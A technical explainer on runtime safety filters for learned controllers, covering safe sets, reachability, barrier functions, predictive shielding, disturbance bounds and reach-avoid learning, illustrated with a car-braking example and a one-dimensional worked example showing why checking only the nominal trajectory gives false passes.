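# Runtime safety filters for learned controllers: verifying a nominal trajectory against every admissible disturbance

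## What a runtime safety filter checks, and why one predicted path is not enough

A runtime safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine it steers. In each control cycle, the controller proposes an action, and the filter either passes it on or replaces it with a safer one. Engineers want such filters mainly for learned controllers. A neural network can drive or fly very well yet come with no proof that it will never crash, and testing is a poor substitute for that proof. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that an automated car would need hundreds of millions of test miles to show that it meets the failure rate the industry usually requires.

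Their worked example is a car heading for an obstacle, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres, so at 6 m/s the car needs 3.6 metres. If it starts 8 metres from the obstacle at that speed, under a controller that never brakes, braking could still prevent a collision during the first 4.4 metres. After that, even full braking can't prevent one, although the car hasn't touched anything yet. So a filter has to check whether a safe way to recover would still exist after the proposed action, not just whether the car is in a collision now.

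In general the system has a state x (for the car, position and speed), a control input u, and a disturbance d. The next state is

x' = f(x, u, d), with d somewhere in a bounded set D.

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) use d to represent everything the model fails to predict, including wind, motor wear and modelling error. The guarantee holds only for disturbances in D, so its value depends heavily on how engineers choose D. The learned controller that proposes actions is called the task policy. The fallback policy is used only to bring the system back to a terminal set, a region where a simple, known terminal controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, the fallback policy is full braking, and the terminal set consists of the states where the car is stopped short of the obstacle.

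Model predictive shielding is the simplest filter of this kind. As Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, the filter starts from the measured state and simulates the task policy for one control interval, then the fallback policy for a fixed horizon. If the simulated path obeys the constraints throughout and ends in the terminal set, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over, which should work because it passed the check in an earlier cycle. The simulated path, which sets every disturbance to zero, is called the nominal trajectory. Kim and colleagues define the procedure on a model with no disturbance term, and Hsu and colleagues also note that basic shielding assumes a fully accurate model.

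### What counts as safe

The maximal safe set contains every state from which some control policy can keep the system within its constraints for ever, whatever disturbances come out of D. Written out, a starting state x₀ belongs to it if

there is a policy π such that, for every sequence d₀, d₁, d₂, … in D and every step k, the state x_k satisfies the constraints.

A single policy must cope with every disturbance sequence, so "there is" has to come before "for every". The policy may react to the state, but it must commit to each input before that step's disturbance arrives. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) states this condition by calling the disturbance "non-measurable". If the order is reversed, the controller can choose its inputs knowing the whole disturbance sequence in advance. Hess and colleagues reverse it in one place, where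 they count a state as unsafe if some disturbance signal defeats every control signal. Read literally, this definition counts as safe some states that only a controller with such advance knowledge could keep safe. Their definition of a robust invariant set, on the next page, uses the correct order, fixing one feedback strategy before letting the disturbance vary.

A designer can require safety against every disturbance sequence or use a chance constraint, which allows violations with some small probability δ. Hsu and colleagues think a chance constraint is fine for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, because the events that kill people on roads are rare and a probabilistic assessment can miss them.

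Given the maximal safe set, the ideal filter passes every action that keeps the next state inside the set for all d in D, and overrides the rest. Hsu and colleagues prove that this filter exists but add that computing it is intractable for most robots of practical interest. Real filters therefore certify some smaller set of states. If a check is sound, its certified set lies inside the maximal safe set, and its conservatism is the part of the maximal set it leaves out. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a robot that never moves can be perfectly safe. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, treat the size of the certified set as the main measure of a filter's quality, because a larger set gives the task policy more freedom.

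Li and colleagues also supply the number that a predictive check computes. Let h(x) be zero or below when the state satisfies the constraints, and let l(x) be zero or below inside the terminal set. The reach-avoid value of a path x₀, …, x_T is

V = max( max_t h(x_t), l(x_T) ).

The constraint counts at every step, because one violation is enough to ruin the path. The terminal condition counts only at the end, because the path may roam outside the terminal set until then. If V is zero or below, the path was safe throughout and finished where the terminal controller can take over. (Hsu and colleagues use the opposite sign, so their formula appears below with its sign reversed.)

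This V scores one path. Li and colleagues also define a value for a state, using the best policy against the worst disturbances, and that value is zero or below exactly where a safe return is guaranteed. Because the two numbers look alike, the path's score is easily mistaken for the state's value.

### Three ways to represent the safe set

In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) sort safety filters by how they represent the safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute the set explicitly, control barrier functions describe it with a formula, and predictive filters define it implicitly as the states from which a backup path exists.

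Hamilton-Jacobi reachability stores a value for every state on a grid. Offline, the algorithm works backwards in time and, at each grid point, pits the best control against the worst disturbance:

V_k(x) = max( h(x), min_u max_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) ), starting from V_H = h.

As the horizon H grows, the set of states with V₀ ≤ 0 approaches the maximal safe set. During each control cycle, the filter only has to look up the value at the worst possible next state and override the action if that value is positive. But the values must first be computed on a grid of states, which grows rapidly with the number of state variables. For a pendulum with two state variables, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, needed a grid of 101 by 201 points and about a minute on a laptop. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, for which a hundred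 points per axis would make a trillion grid points.

A control barrier function b packs a safe set into one expression, with b(x) ≥ 0 inside the set and b(x) < 0 outside. The filter then limits how fast b may fall in a step:

b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. Near the edge of the set the permitted fall shrinks to nothing. Online, the filter looks for the input closest to the proposed one that meets this condition, which for many continuous-time models is a small quadratic program. The hard part comes beforehand. Nobody has a general recipe for finding b, especially when actuators are limited, and the functions that people do find usually cover only part of the maximal safe set.

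The car also shows that, even with a perfect safe set, the filter's design affects when it intervenes. Hess and colleagues give their barrier filter the exact maximal safe set, with α(b) = 2b. At 6 m/s, its constraint starts to require braking 6.6 metres from the obstacle, while a filter that simply switches at the edge of the same set starts braking at 3.6 metres. The barrier filter brakes more gently, but it starts restricting the task policy three metres sooner.

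Predictive filters store only the small terminal set. In each cycle, the filter searches for a sequence of inputs that takes the system from its current state to the terminal set without breaking a constraint, keeping the first input as close as possible to the proposed one. For nonlinear systems, this search is a nonconvex optimisation over the whole horizon that has to finish within the control cycle. Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding as the simulation-based variant, which replaces the search with one run of a fixed fallback policy. This takes far less computation, but a state fails the check if the fallback policy can't recover from it, even if another policy could.

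The finite planning horizon also makes the filter more restrictive. In the car example, Hess and colleagues plan thirty steps of 0.05 seconds, long enough for the car to slow by 7.5 m/s, so a car going faster than that fails the check however far away the obstacle is. Kim and colleagues note that because the check runs along the fallback path, a filter may override a task policy that would have stayed safe on its own. A method called gatekeeper avoids some of these overrides by looking for the latest moment at which switching to the fallback policy would still work.

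Wabersich and colleagues tested all three families of filter on the same inverted pendulum. The barrier filter's safe set was notably smaller than the Hamilton-Jacobi one. The predictive filter with a twenty-step horizon did best. Its safe set even contained the Hamilton-Jacobi set, but only because the researchers had shrunk the latter to allow for numerical error. With a two-step horizon, the predictive filter changed the proposed inputs more than any other method. The twenty-step horizon increased the computation per cycle by several orders of magnitude.

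The descriptions so far assumed an exact model and no disturbance, but each family of methods has a robust version. Hamilton-Jacobi methods already include the worst disturbance in the recursion, and robust barrier functions include it in the one-step condition. Predictive filters have to tighten their constraints along the whole path, and Wabersich and colleagues list the complexity of doing this among the approach's main drawbacks.

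### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single state variable is enough to show what goes wrong without that tightening:

x' = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 0.25 and |w| ≤ 0.1.

Here w is the disturbance. With no control, x moves 20% further from zero at every step. The constraint is |x| ≤ 1, and the terminal set is |x| ≤ 0.25, with terminal controller u = −x. Inside the terminal set, that controller gives x' = 0.2x + w, whose magnitude is at most 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so the state never leaves the set and the input never exceeds its limit. In the notation above, h(x) = |x| − 1 and l(x) = |x| − 0.25.

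How large is the maximal safe set? Take x positive. Near the upper edge, the best available input is full braking, u = −0.25, and the worst disturbance is w = +0.1. Together they give

x' = 1.2x − 0.15,

which leaves x unchanged at exactly 0.75. Above that point, the excess over 0.75 grows by a fifth at every step and eventually carries the state past 1. At or below it, the controller can always choose u so that 1.2x + u lies between −0.65 and 0.65, and then no disturbance can push the next state beyond 0.75. The negative side is a mirror image. The maximal safe set is |x| ≤ 0.75.

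A second method gives the same answer and also shows how long a controller can guarantee to keep a state outside the safe set within the constraints. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) uses the set C_k of states that some controller can keep within the constraints for at least k steps against any disturbance. C₀ is the constraint set itself, each later set lies inside the one before, and the limit, unless it is empty, is the maximal safe set. In the example, the edge c_k of C_k obeys c_{k+1} = (c_k + 0.15)/1.2, which gives 1, 0.958, 0.924, 0.895 and so on, approaching 0.75. A state at x = 0.9 lies between c_2 and c_3, so some controller can guarantee two more steps within the constraints, but none can guarantee three.

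The limit can be empty, and the same system shows why the order of the quantifiers matters. If the constraint is tightened to |x| ≤ 0.05, a controller that saw each w in advance could cancel it and keep the state at zero forever. With the quantifiers in the right order, the controller must choose its input before w is known, and the system then has no safe states, because w alone spreads the next state over a range of 0.2 and the constraint allows only 0.1.

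### The false pass

For the earlier constraint |x| ≤ 1, we run the disturbance-free check from x = 0.9, with full braking as both the proposed action and the fallback policy. The second column below shows the nominal trajectory, and the third shows the trajectory when w = +0.1 at every step.

| Step | x with w = 0 | x with w = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 0.930 |
| 2 | 0.746 | 0.966 |
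| 3 | 0.645 | 1.009 |
| 4 | 0.524 | constraint already broken |
| 5 | 0.379 | |
| 6 | 0.205 | |

The nominal trajectory enters the terminal set at step six. Its reach-avoid value, determined by the terminal term, is 0.205 − 0.25 = −0.045. This is negative, so the check passes. But the disturbed system violates the constraint at step three, even with full braking throughout.

Repeating the check from the measured state in every cycle does not catch the problem, because the disturbance-free path from 0.93 still reaches the terminal set in seven steps, and so does the one from 0.966. A filter with an eight-step horizon therefore reports a pass in every cycle until the violation. The usual proof that a predictive filter keeps working, as Wabersich and colleagues present it, argues by induction that the last plan is still valid after its first step is dropped. That only holds if the system is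 where the last plan put it. If a disturbance has moved it elsewhere, the optimisation may have no solution. The standard remedy is to relax the constraints slightly, at a penalty, which restores a solution but not necessarily a safe one.

No filter could guarantee safety from x = 0.9, so a fairer test starts at x = 0.7, inside the maximal safe set, with the task policy proposing u = 0. The predicted path goes to 0.84 and then, under full braking, to 0.758, 0.660, 0.542, 0.400 and 0.230. The last state is inside the terminal set, so the action passes, even though 0.84 is outside the maximal safe set, which ends at 0.75. With w = +0.1 at every step, the same inputs lead to 0.94, 0.978 and 1.024, so the filter has let a safe system become unsafe. At x = 0.7, the ideal filter would accept only inputs between −0.25 and −0.19, whereas the disturbance-free check, given nine steps, accepts anything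 up to +0.16.

A filter that checks only the nominal trajectory certifies the entire constraint set, because even from x = 1, full braking without disturbance reaches the terminal set in eight steps. This certified set is a third larger than the maximal safe set, so the filter wrongly certifies all the extra states.

A constant push at full strength would be unlikely if w were independent noise from step to step, but D also has to cover model error, which doesn't average out. A slope or a load that the model leaves out pushes the same way every time. A weaker constant push can also break the constraint. From 0.9, any constant w above 0.07 eventually does, because at 0.07 full braking only just holds the state where it is. In the car example, if a downhill stretch takes 1 m/s² off the braking, a filter that waits until the car is 3.6 metres from the obstacle, as the disturbance-free model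 allows, lets it hit the obstacle at about 2.7 m/s.

So a negative value on the nominal trajectory proves nothing about the disturbed system. Li and colleagues conclude the same and require a value of zero or below on every path that a disturbance realisation (one particular sequence drawn from D) can produce. They name two ways to check this. The filter can hold the planned inputs fixed and follow how far disturbances push the state off the nominal trajectory, or it can add a tracking controller that steers the state back towards that trajectory and bound the remaining deviation. In the example, the terminal set alone secures |x| ≤ 0.25, a third of the maximal safe set, so the useful measure of a sound check is how far between 0.25 and 0.75 its certified set reaches.

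## Choosing the disturbance set, the constraints and the terminal region

The one-dimensional example used a limit of 1 on |x|, a bound of 0.1 on the disturbance, and a terminal set ending at 0.25. Designers of real systems have to make the same three choices before a safety check can be meaningful. The disturbance bound is usually the hardest to choose, because no data sheet lists all of a model's errors.

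Engineers call the declared range of conditions the operational design domain. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) compare it in *Gameplay Filters* to a social contract between a system's operator and the public. For their walking robots, the domain specifies the states in which someone may switch the robot on, the states that count as failure, and the disturbance set D.

### Constraints as inequalities

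Many filters require the constraints to form a polytope, the set of states that satisfy Hx ≤ h. Each row of the matrix H and the matching entry of the vector h set one limit. For example, |x| ≤ 1 gives the two rows x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1. The constraint function h(x) from the previous section is then the largest entry of Hx − h. Gruber and Althoff write the constraints of a twelve-state quadrotor this way in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, with every position and velocity between −3 and 3 and the two tilt angles within 45 degrees. The four inputs have limits of the same form.

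Polytopes are convenient because a filter can test a whole region of states against them at once. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, do this for an ellipsoid with centre c and shape matrix S. For each row H_j they check that

H_j c + √(H_j S H_jᵀ) ≤ h_j.

The first term locates the centre, and the second measures how far the ellipsoid reaches towards that limit.

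Obstacles don't fit this form because the free space around an obstacle is not convex. The designer can commit to passing on one side, or replace the linear constraints with a distance function. The choice of distance also matters. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, keep a car on a track by limiting how far its centre of gravity is from the centreline. They don't allow for the car's width, so the constraint can hold while two wheels are over the edge.

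### How wind, friction and model error enter D

D already covers wind, motor wear and modelling error. Nguyen and colleagues add contact forces, terrain friction, manufacturing tolerances, variations in actuator performance and errors in the state estimate. They suggest enlarging both D and the set of failure states to account for moderate estimation errors.

In the one-dimensional example, w adds the same amount to the next state whatever the state and input are. Often the effect depends on both, and the model becomes

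x' = f(x, u) + g(x, u)d, with d in D,

where f(x, u) is now the prediction without disturbance and g converts d into a change of state. Sahin and colleagues let the sideways disturbance on their car grow with its speed v. Its size is at most 0.3·s(|v| + 1), where s is a scale between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, that allows 0.3 m/s of sideways drift at 1 m/s and 3.15 m/s at 20 m/s. A constant bound would have to allow 3.15 m/s at every speed, and the filter would refuse many slow manoeuvres that are safe.

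The disturbance can also depend on the action. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, test a simulated car whose steering command randomly changes sign. The disturbance has no effect when the car drives straight, and its effect grows as the car steers harder, so a filter can reduce the effect by steering less.

Friction is awkward to include in the disturbance set D because it scales the tyre forces and usually stays the same for a while. If a designer includes it, the check must hold even when friction changes at every step in the worst possible way. Sahin and colleagues instead treat friction as a separate parameter that stays constant over each prediction.

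### What an error in the bound costs

For the one-dimensional system, the effect of the bound has a formula. The reasoning that gave |x| ≤ 0.75 for a bound of 0.1 gives, for a general bound w_max, the maximal safe set

|x| ≤ 5(0.25 − w_max).

When w_max is below 0.05, the constraint |x| ≤ 1 determines the edge of the set instead of the formula. The formula also stops applying before it reaches zero. At w_max ≈ 0.208, the edge of the set is also at 0.208, and for any larger w_max the set is empty because w alone can push the state out.

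| Bound w_max | Maximal safe set |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| 0.10 | \|x\| ≤ 0.75 |
| 0.15 | \|x\| ≤ 0.50 |
| 0.20 | \|x\| ≤ 0.25 |
| above 0.208 | empty |

An error in the bound therefore moves the edge by five times as much. Suppose the designer assumes a bound of 0.05 when the true bound is 0.1. An ideal filter then certifies every state up to 1, and the proof is correct for the assumed bound. But from x = 1, full braking with w = 0.1 leads to 1.05, which violates the constraint in a single step. If the designer assumes 0.2, the filter certifies nothing beyond 0.25 and excludes two thirds of the true safe set, and at 0.21 it certifies no states.

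A disturbance bound that is too small is easier to detect than one that is too large. After each step, the filter can compare the measured state with the prediction, and a difference outside D proves that the bound is too small, often before any constraint is violated. A bound that is too large raises the override rate, but a log of overrides doesn't show which ones were unnecessary.

### Bounds from judgement and from recorded data

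The simplest way to choose the disturbance set and the constraints is to rely on an engineer's judgement. Nguyen and colleagues chose a force of up to 50 newtons on the torso for two four-legged robots, and counted it as a failure if anything but a foot touched the ground. In tests on the first robot, the filter withstood 33 of the 35 pulls that stayed below the bound or exceeded it by no more than roughly 10%, and the weakest pull in a failed run peaked at 52.7 newtons. The second robot fell only when pulled with more than 104 newtons. The first robot also crossed irregular ground, which the domain did not include, in all ten runs with the filter, compared with five of ten with its unfiltered walking policy. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of terrain, and the 50-newton bound does not explain it.

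Conformance identification takes the bound from recordings. A model conforms to the data if its disturbance set is large enough to explain every recorded step. Gruber and Althoff look for a matrix A, a matrix B, a centre c and a list of half-widths g that minimise the sum of the half-widths, subject to

|x_{k+1} − A x_k − B u_k − c| ≤ g for every recorded step k.

This is a linear program that fits the model and the box-shaped disturbance set together. The more common method first fits A and B by least squares, then draws a box around the errors. In the comparison, the volume of that box fluctuated as data came in and at times exceeded the volume of the true set.

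If the real system is linear, the joint method normally makes the disturbance box too small. It chooses the smallest box that fits the data, and the true box also fits, so the chosen box can't be wider than the true one. In a three-state example with true disturbances of up to 0.04, a hundred recorded steps gave limits between 0.0361 and 0.0395. Some engineers multiply the estimate by a safety factor, but Gruber and Althoff object that nobody knows how to choose the factor without becoming far too cautious.

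They monitor the bound during operation instead. When a new measurement falls outside the box, their filter stretches the box just far enough to include it, then recomputes the safe set and the fallback controller. This happened 38 times over 100,000 steps of the three-state example, mostly early on. An update took 57 milliseconds on average, within the control step of 100 milliseconds. It took 145 milliseconds for a six-state quadrotor and about a second, or ten control steps, for a twelve-state one. Until an update finishes, the old fallback controller runs without a guarantee. The method repairs a broken guarantee quickly, but it can't prevent the first violation of the bound, which matters for disturbances like a large gust on an otherwise calm day.

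### Bounds from learned models

A neural network can predict the next state and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. Most designs use an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained on the same data. Each network estimates how noisy the system is, and disagreement between the networks suggests that there was too little training data.

Gronauer and colleagues build one tube per network and require all of them to satisfy the constraints. They assume that their model is accurate enough for the real state to always lie in or between the tubes, and admit that this is a very strong assumption. Their method broke significantly fewer constraints during training than comparable learning methods, and none when they added a rough physical model.

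Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, separate noise from ignorance. They bound only the noise, which they write as L(x, u)w with ‖w‖² ≤ ε. The networks supply an estimate of L, while the designer chooses ε, because a variance alone doesn't say where the noise stops. For ignorance they compute a ratio. With a single state variable it is

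noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the networks' predictions),

which is near 1 when the networks agree and near 0 when they don't. The filter rejects any plan that enters a region where the ratio is too low. Inside the permitted region, the proof assumes that the networks never underestimate the noise and that their average prediction has no bias.

To test the bound, the researchers simulated a pole balanced on a cart 100,000 times, and the trajectories stayed inside the tube throughout. But they had supplied the true ε and the smoothness constants, and had trained the networks on 30,000 runs. The test therefore supports the method of growing the tube from a correct bound, but gives little evidence about whether an ensemble can find a correct bound from scarce data. It also rarely covers the worst case, because random noise rarely lines up in the worst direction. The benchmarks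 on a pendulum, a cart and a twelve-state drone used a simpler version without the formal guarantee. It still broke fewer constraints than the method of Gronauer and colleagues, especially on the cart and the drone.

Seo and Bajcsy deal with a harder case, in which nobody can specify the disturbance directly. Their filter uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how that list will change. A push of 50 newtons has no obvious counterpart in the latent state. They therefore limit how far the worst case may depart from the model's predicted distribution, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A second limit excludes latent states unlike anything in the training data. Without it, a simulated adversary could produce impossible failures, and the filter would block safe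 actions.

They set both limits by conformal prediction. They note the largest score in each trajectory of a held-out set of recordings, then choose a limit that 99% of those trajectories stay under. A new trajectory then stays under the limit at every step with probability at least 99%, provided it comes from the same source as the held-out ones. A new floor surface could break that condition, and so could the filter itself, by steering the robot into states that are rare in the recordings.

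They also measured conservatism directly, on a simulated car whose true safe set they could compute. The car moved at 1 m/s with disturbances of up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. A filter that used only the model's average prediction approved 34% of the unsafe states and failed in 22% of test runs. A filter that used the worst of ten sampled predictions failed in 3.4% of runs but rejected 16% of the safe states. The calibrated bound did better on both counts, with 2.1% failures and 2.3% of safe states rejected, though it still approved 6.6% of the unsafe ones. On a real robot arm, it cut failures from 44% to 13%. These improvements are large, but the bound is still far from guaranteeing safety.

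### Bounds that change while the system runs

A single bound has to cover the worst conditions in the whole domain, so the filter is as conservative on a dry road as on a wet one. Some filters therefore take the conditions as an input. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, estimate the disturbance bound for a walking robot from its recent states and actions. They feed the estimate to a network trained to output a safety value for many different bounds. If the robot starts to slip, the estimated bound grows and the filter intervenes earlier. But the estimate uses only recent history, so it can't account for a patch of ice two metres ahead.

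An adaptive bound can also rise too late. In the one-dimensional example, a filter with w_max = 0.05 correctly certifies x = 0.9. If the bound then rises to 0.1, the maximal safe set shrinks to 0.75, and no controller can guarantee a return from 0.9. The earlier certificate was valid only while disturbances stayed within 0.05. A designer who wants a guarantee across the change has to include the change in D, which loses part of the benefit of the adaptive bound.

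Sahin and colleagues trained one network for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 and disturbance scales from 0 to 1. In simulation, this adaptive filter kept the car on the track in every trial when given the correct friction. A network trained only for a friction of 0.92 failed in every trial at 0.4 and 0.6, and in a third to more than half of the trials at 1.2 and above. They then gave the adaptive filter wrong friction values. Errors of about 0.1 did no harm. At a true friction of 0.92, a value 0.2 too low led to violations in 40% of trials, a value 0.2 too high in 43%, and an error of 0.3 in roughly 90%.

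Underestimating friction can be dangerous because a low friction value does not cover higher ones in the way that a large disturbance bound covers smaller ones. Every w allowed by |w| ≤ 0.1 is also allowed by |w| ≤ 0.2, so a certificate for the larger bound also holds for the smaller one. A certificate for a friction of 0.72 holds only at 0.72, and a steering correction computed for a slippery road can throw the car off a grippy one. A cautious filter therefore has to consider a range of friction values. When the filter used the worst safety value over a band 10% either side of the friction estimate, the car stayed on unfamiliar tracks in every trial and its average speed fell from 13.07 to 12.66 m/s.

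On slippery ground, overestimating friction is still much worse than underestimating it. When the true friction was 0.72, assuming 0.92 caused violations in 73% of trials, while assuming 0.52 caused them in 17%. The filter also kept a full-size car within bounds while a professional driver tried to leave the track. The surface had a friction of 0.92, and the filter assumed values between 0.80 and 1.00. Errors that small had been harmless in simulation, so the road tests don't show what a bad estimate would do to a real car.

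### The terminal set and its controller

The standard construction of a terminal set starts from an equilibrium, such as a drone's hover. Near it, the designer replaces the model with a linear one, x' = Ax + Bu + w, measuring x and u from the equilibrium and counting the linearisation error as part of w. The terminal controller is u = Kx. A common way to choose K is the linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. The terminal set Ω then has to meet three conditions:

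- every state in Ω satisfies the constraints;
- Kx stays within the input limits for every x in Ω;
- (A + BK)x + w lies in Ω for every x in Ω and every w in D.

The choice of K strongly affects the size of the terminal set and the horizon the check needs. The next table shows three controllers for the one-dimensional system, with the largest terminal set that the input limit allows for each. The last column gives the fewest steps in which any controller can guarantee to bring the state from x = 0.7 into that set when w_max = 0.1. A sound check needs a horizon at least that long to certify x = 0.7.

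| Terminal controller | Terminal set | Largest w_max it tolerates | Steps from x = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −x | \|x\| ≤ 0.25 | 0.20 | 13 |
| u = −x/2 | \|x\| ≤ 0.50 | 0.15 | 9 |
| u = −x/3 | \|x\| ≤ 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 |

A gentler controller reaches its input limit farther from the origin, so its terminal set can be larger and the horizon shorter. It also tolerates less disturbance, so a designer who raises w_max has to check the terminal set again. In the one-dimensional example, the terminal set for u = −x/3 is the entire maximal safe set, and prediction cannot enlarge it. For a drone with twelve states, a linear controller usually keeps only a small region around hover safe, and the filter needs the prediction horizon to cover the rest of the safe set.

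Gruber and Althoff relax the third condition. Their terminal controller must always respect the constraints, but the state may leave Ω temporarily. They define Ω as the set of states the system can reach after k steps under u = Kx and any admissible disturbance, starting from anywhere in the constraint set. Then they check that a system starting in Ω respects all state and input limits for the next k steps. If it does, it must be back in Ω after those k steps, because every system that starts within the constraints is in Ω k steps later. The same argument then applies to the next k steps, and so on. A drone near the edge of Ω and moving outwards can therefore overshoot before it turns round. In the one-dimensional example with u = −x, one step shrinks |x| ≤ 1 to |x| ≤ 0.3, which fails the check because the controller would need an input of 0.3, which is over the limit. Two steps give |x|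 ≤ 0.16, which passes.

They use this small set to compute a larger one, from which a planned sequence of corrections leads back to Ω within a chosen horizon. They prove that a longer horizon never makes the larger set smaller, by the size measure they optimise. So they lengthen the horizon until the set stops growing or the horizon reaches 50 steps. For the six-state quadrotor this optimisation took 19 seconds, whereas they gave up after 24 hours on an established method for computing an invariant set. With twelve states the optimisation took 40 minutes. That is acceptable before deployment but too slow during operation, so the updates made then only rescale the sets already found.

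Linearising is less natural for a walking robot, and Nguyen and colleagues use a stable stance as the terminal set, with a terminal controller that holds a fixed pose. The controller withstood pulls of at least 140 newtons from every direction they tried, nearly three times the bound in their domain, but such tests can't prove that it would hold the stance forever.

A terminal set can also grow with experience. Frauenknecht and colleagues start with the region in which a simple initial controller is safe. After each training episode they add the states from which the filter found a certified path into that region, since a system that safely reaches the old set can then use that set's controller. The enlarged set is in theory as safe as the original, but in practice they store only the starting points of successful plans, discard outliers and draw a convex shape around the rest. That shape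 can contain states from which no plan ever succeeded, and they advise checking by hand that it is cautious enough.

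## Training the fallback policy that produces the nominal trajectory

The fallback policy, which has to steer the system into the terminal set, is usually a neural network. Filters are needed because nobody can prove a network safe, but *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) explains that the fallback can still be a network if it serves as an "untrusted oracle" that only proposes a path. If the path is bad, the check fails and the filter refuses the action. So long as the check is sound, a poor fallback reduces the number of states the filter can certify but does not make the system unsafe.

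The downside can be large. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the check is exact and the fallback brakes with a fixed force whenever the state is outside the terminal set.

| Braking force of the fallback | Certified set reaches up to |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (the limit) | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 |

Every 0.05 of unused braking takes 0.25 off the certified set, and at 0.15 only the terminal set is left.

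### The reach-avoid recursion

To train a good fallback, an algorithm needs a value for each state, not just a score for each path. Li and colleagues define it by a recursion:

V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ l(x), min_u max_d V(x') } }, with x' = f(x, u, d).

This recursion adds only one term to the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion: l(x), the final score if the path stopped at x. The minimum around l(x) selects the better of stopping and continuing.

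In the one-dimensional example, V is −0.15 for every |x| from 0.1 up to 0.75. From any of those states, the controller can get within 0.1 of zero, but it can't guarantee getting closer because the last disturbance can always push the state that far from zero. V jumps to 0.5 at |x| = 0.75.

The recursion has more than one solution at the edge state x = 0.75. Full braking and the worst disturbance leave the state where it is, so V(0.75) appears on both sides of the equation, and any number between −0.15 and 0.5 solves it. The correct value is 0.5, since the state may never reach the terminal set, but an algorithm could just as well arrive at −0.1, which would wrongly indicate a safe return. Here the ambiguity affects only the two edge states. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which states can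 drift away from the target forever without violating a constraint, and the recursion has wrong solutions over a whole range of states.

Reinforcement learning relies on applying such a recursion repeatedly to an initial guess. The process is guaranteed to converge to a single answer if the recursion is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses by a fixed factor below one. Taking minima and maxima never widens this gap but may leave it unchanged. For example, at x = 0.75, the guesses −0.1 and 0.4 stay 0.5 apart however often the algorithm repeats the step.

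Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With the worst disturbance that Li and colleagues later added, their version is

V(x) = (1 − γ) max{ l(x), h(x) } + γ max{ h(x), min{ l(x), min_u max_d V(x') } }.

This works as if the episode ended with probability 1 − γ at every step and the state got the score for stopping there. Each application now multiplies the gap by at most γ, and the only solution at x = 0.75 is 0.5.

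The discount makes the value function more conservative. Outside the terminal set the added term is positive, so it raises V and leaves fewer states at zero or below. Hsu and colleagues proved that the resulting set always lies inside the true one, grows with γ, and approaches the true set as γ approaches 1, so they raise γ gradually during training. In the one-dimensional example, the set ends at about 0.54 for γ = 0.9 and at 0.748 for γ = 0.99. An older discounted recursion for avoiding failure alone lacks this guarantee. Its added term, h(x), is negative wherever the constraints hold, so it makes states look safer than they are.

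Discounting also helps the fallback make progress. At x = 0.5, an input of −0.2 leaves the state at 0.5 under the worst disturbance. The undiscounted value is −0.15 after either this input or full braking, so a policy guided by that value might stay at 0.5 indefinitely. With a discount, an earlier return gives a lower value, which makes full braking the better input.

The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues puts the discount elsewhere:

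V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ l(x), γ min_u max_d V(x') } }.

Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so V is negative on exactly the right set for every γ, and there is no need to raise γ during training. If γ times the dynamics' Lipschitz constant (the most by which one step can magnify the distance between two states) is below 1, V is also continuous, which makes it easier for a network to learn. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves a similar result in continuous time. In the one-dimensional example the constant is 1.2, so γ has to stay below 0.83. But with γ that low, the value at x = 0.7 is only about −0.01, and a tiny error in the network could flip its sign.

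### From exact iteration to three networks

Policy iteration would find the best fallback if a computer could treat every state separately. Li and colleagues alternate two steps, each applied at every state. The first computes the value of the current policy π_k against its worst disturbance. The second picks the input that gives the lowest value, assuming the first step's values apply from the next state onward.

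The proof that this works is short. Write T for one application of the discounted recursion. Switching to the new policy for a single step can't raise the value anywhere, because the old input was among the options. The recursion preserves order, so switching for a second step can't raise it either, and so on for ever. This gives

V of π_k ≥ T(V of π_k) ≥ V of π_{k+1} ≥ V*,

where V* is the best achievable value. The values fall, or stay put, at every state in every round, and they can't fall below V*. When they stop falling, they solve the recursion, and because it is a contraction, V* is its only solution. No state from which the fallback can recover is ever lost along the way.

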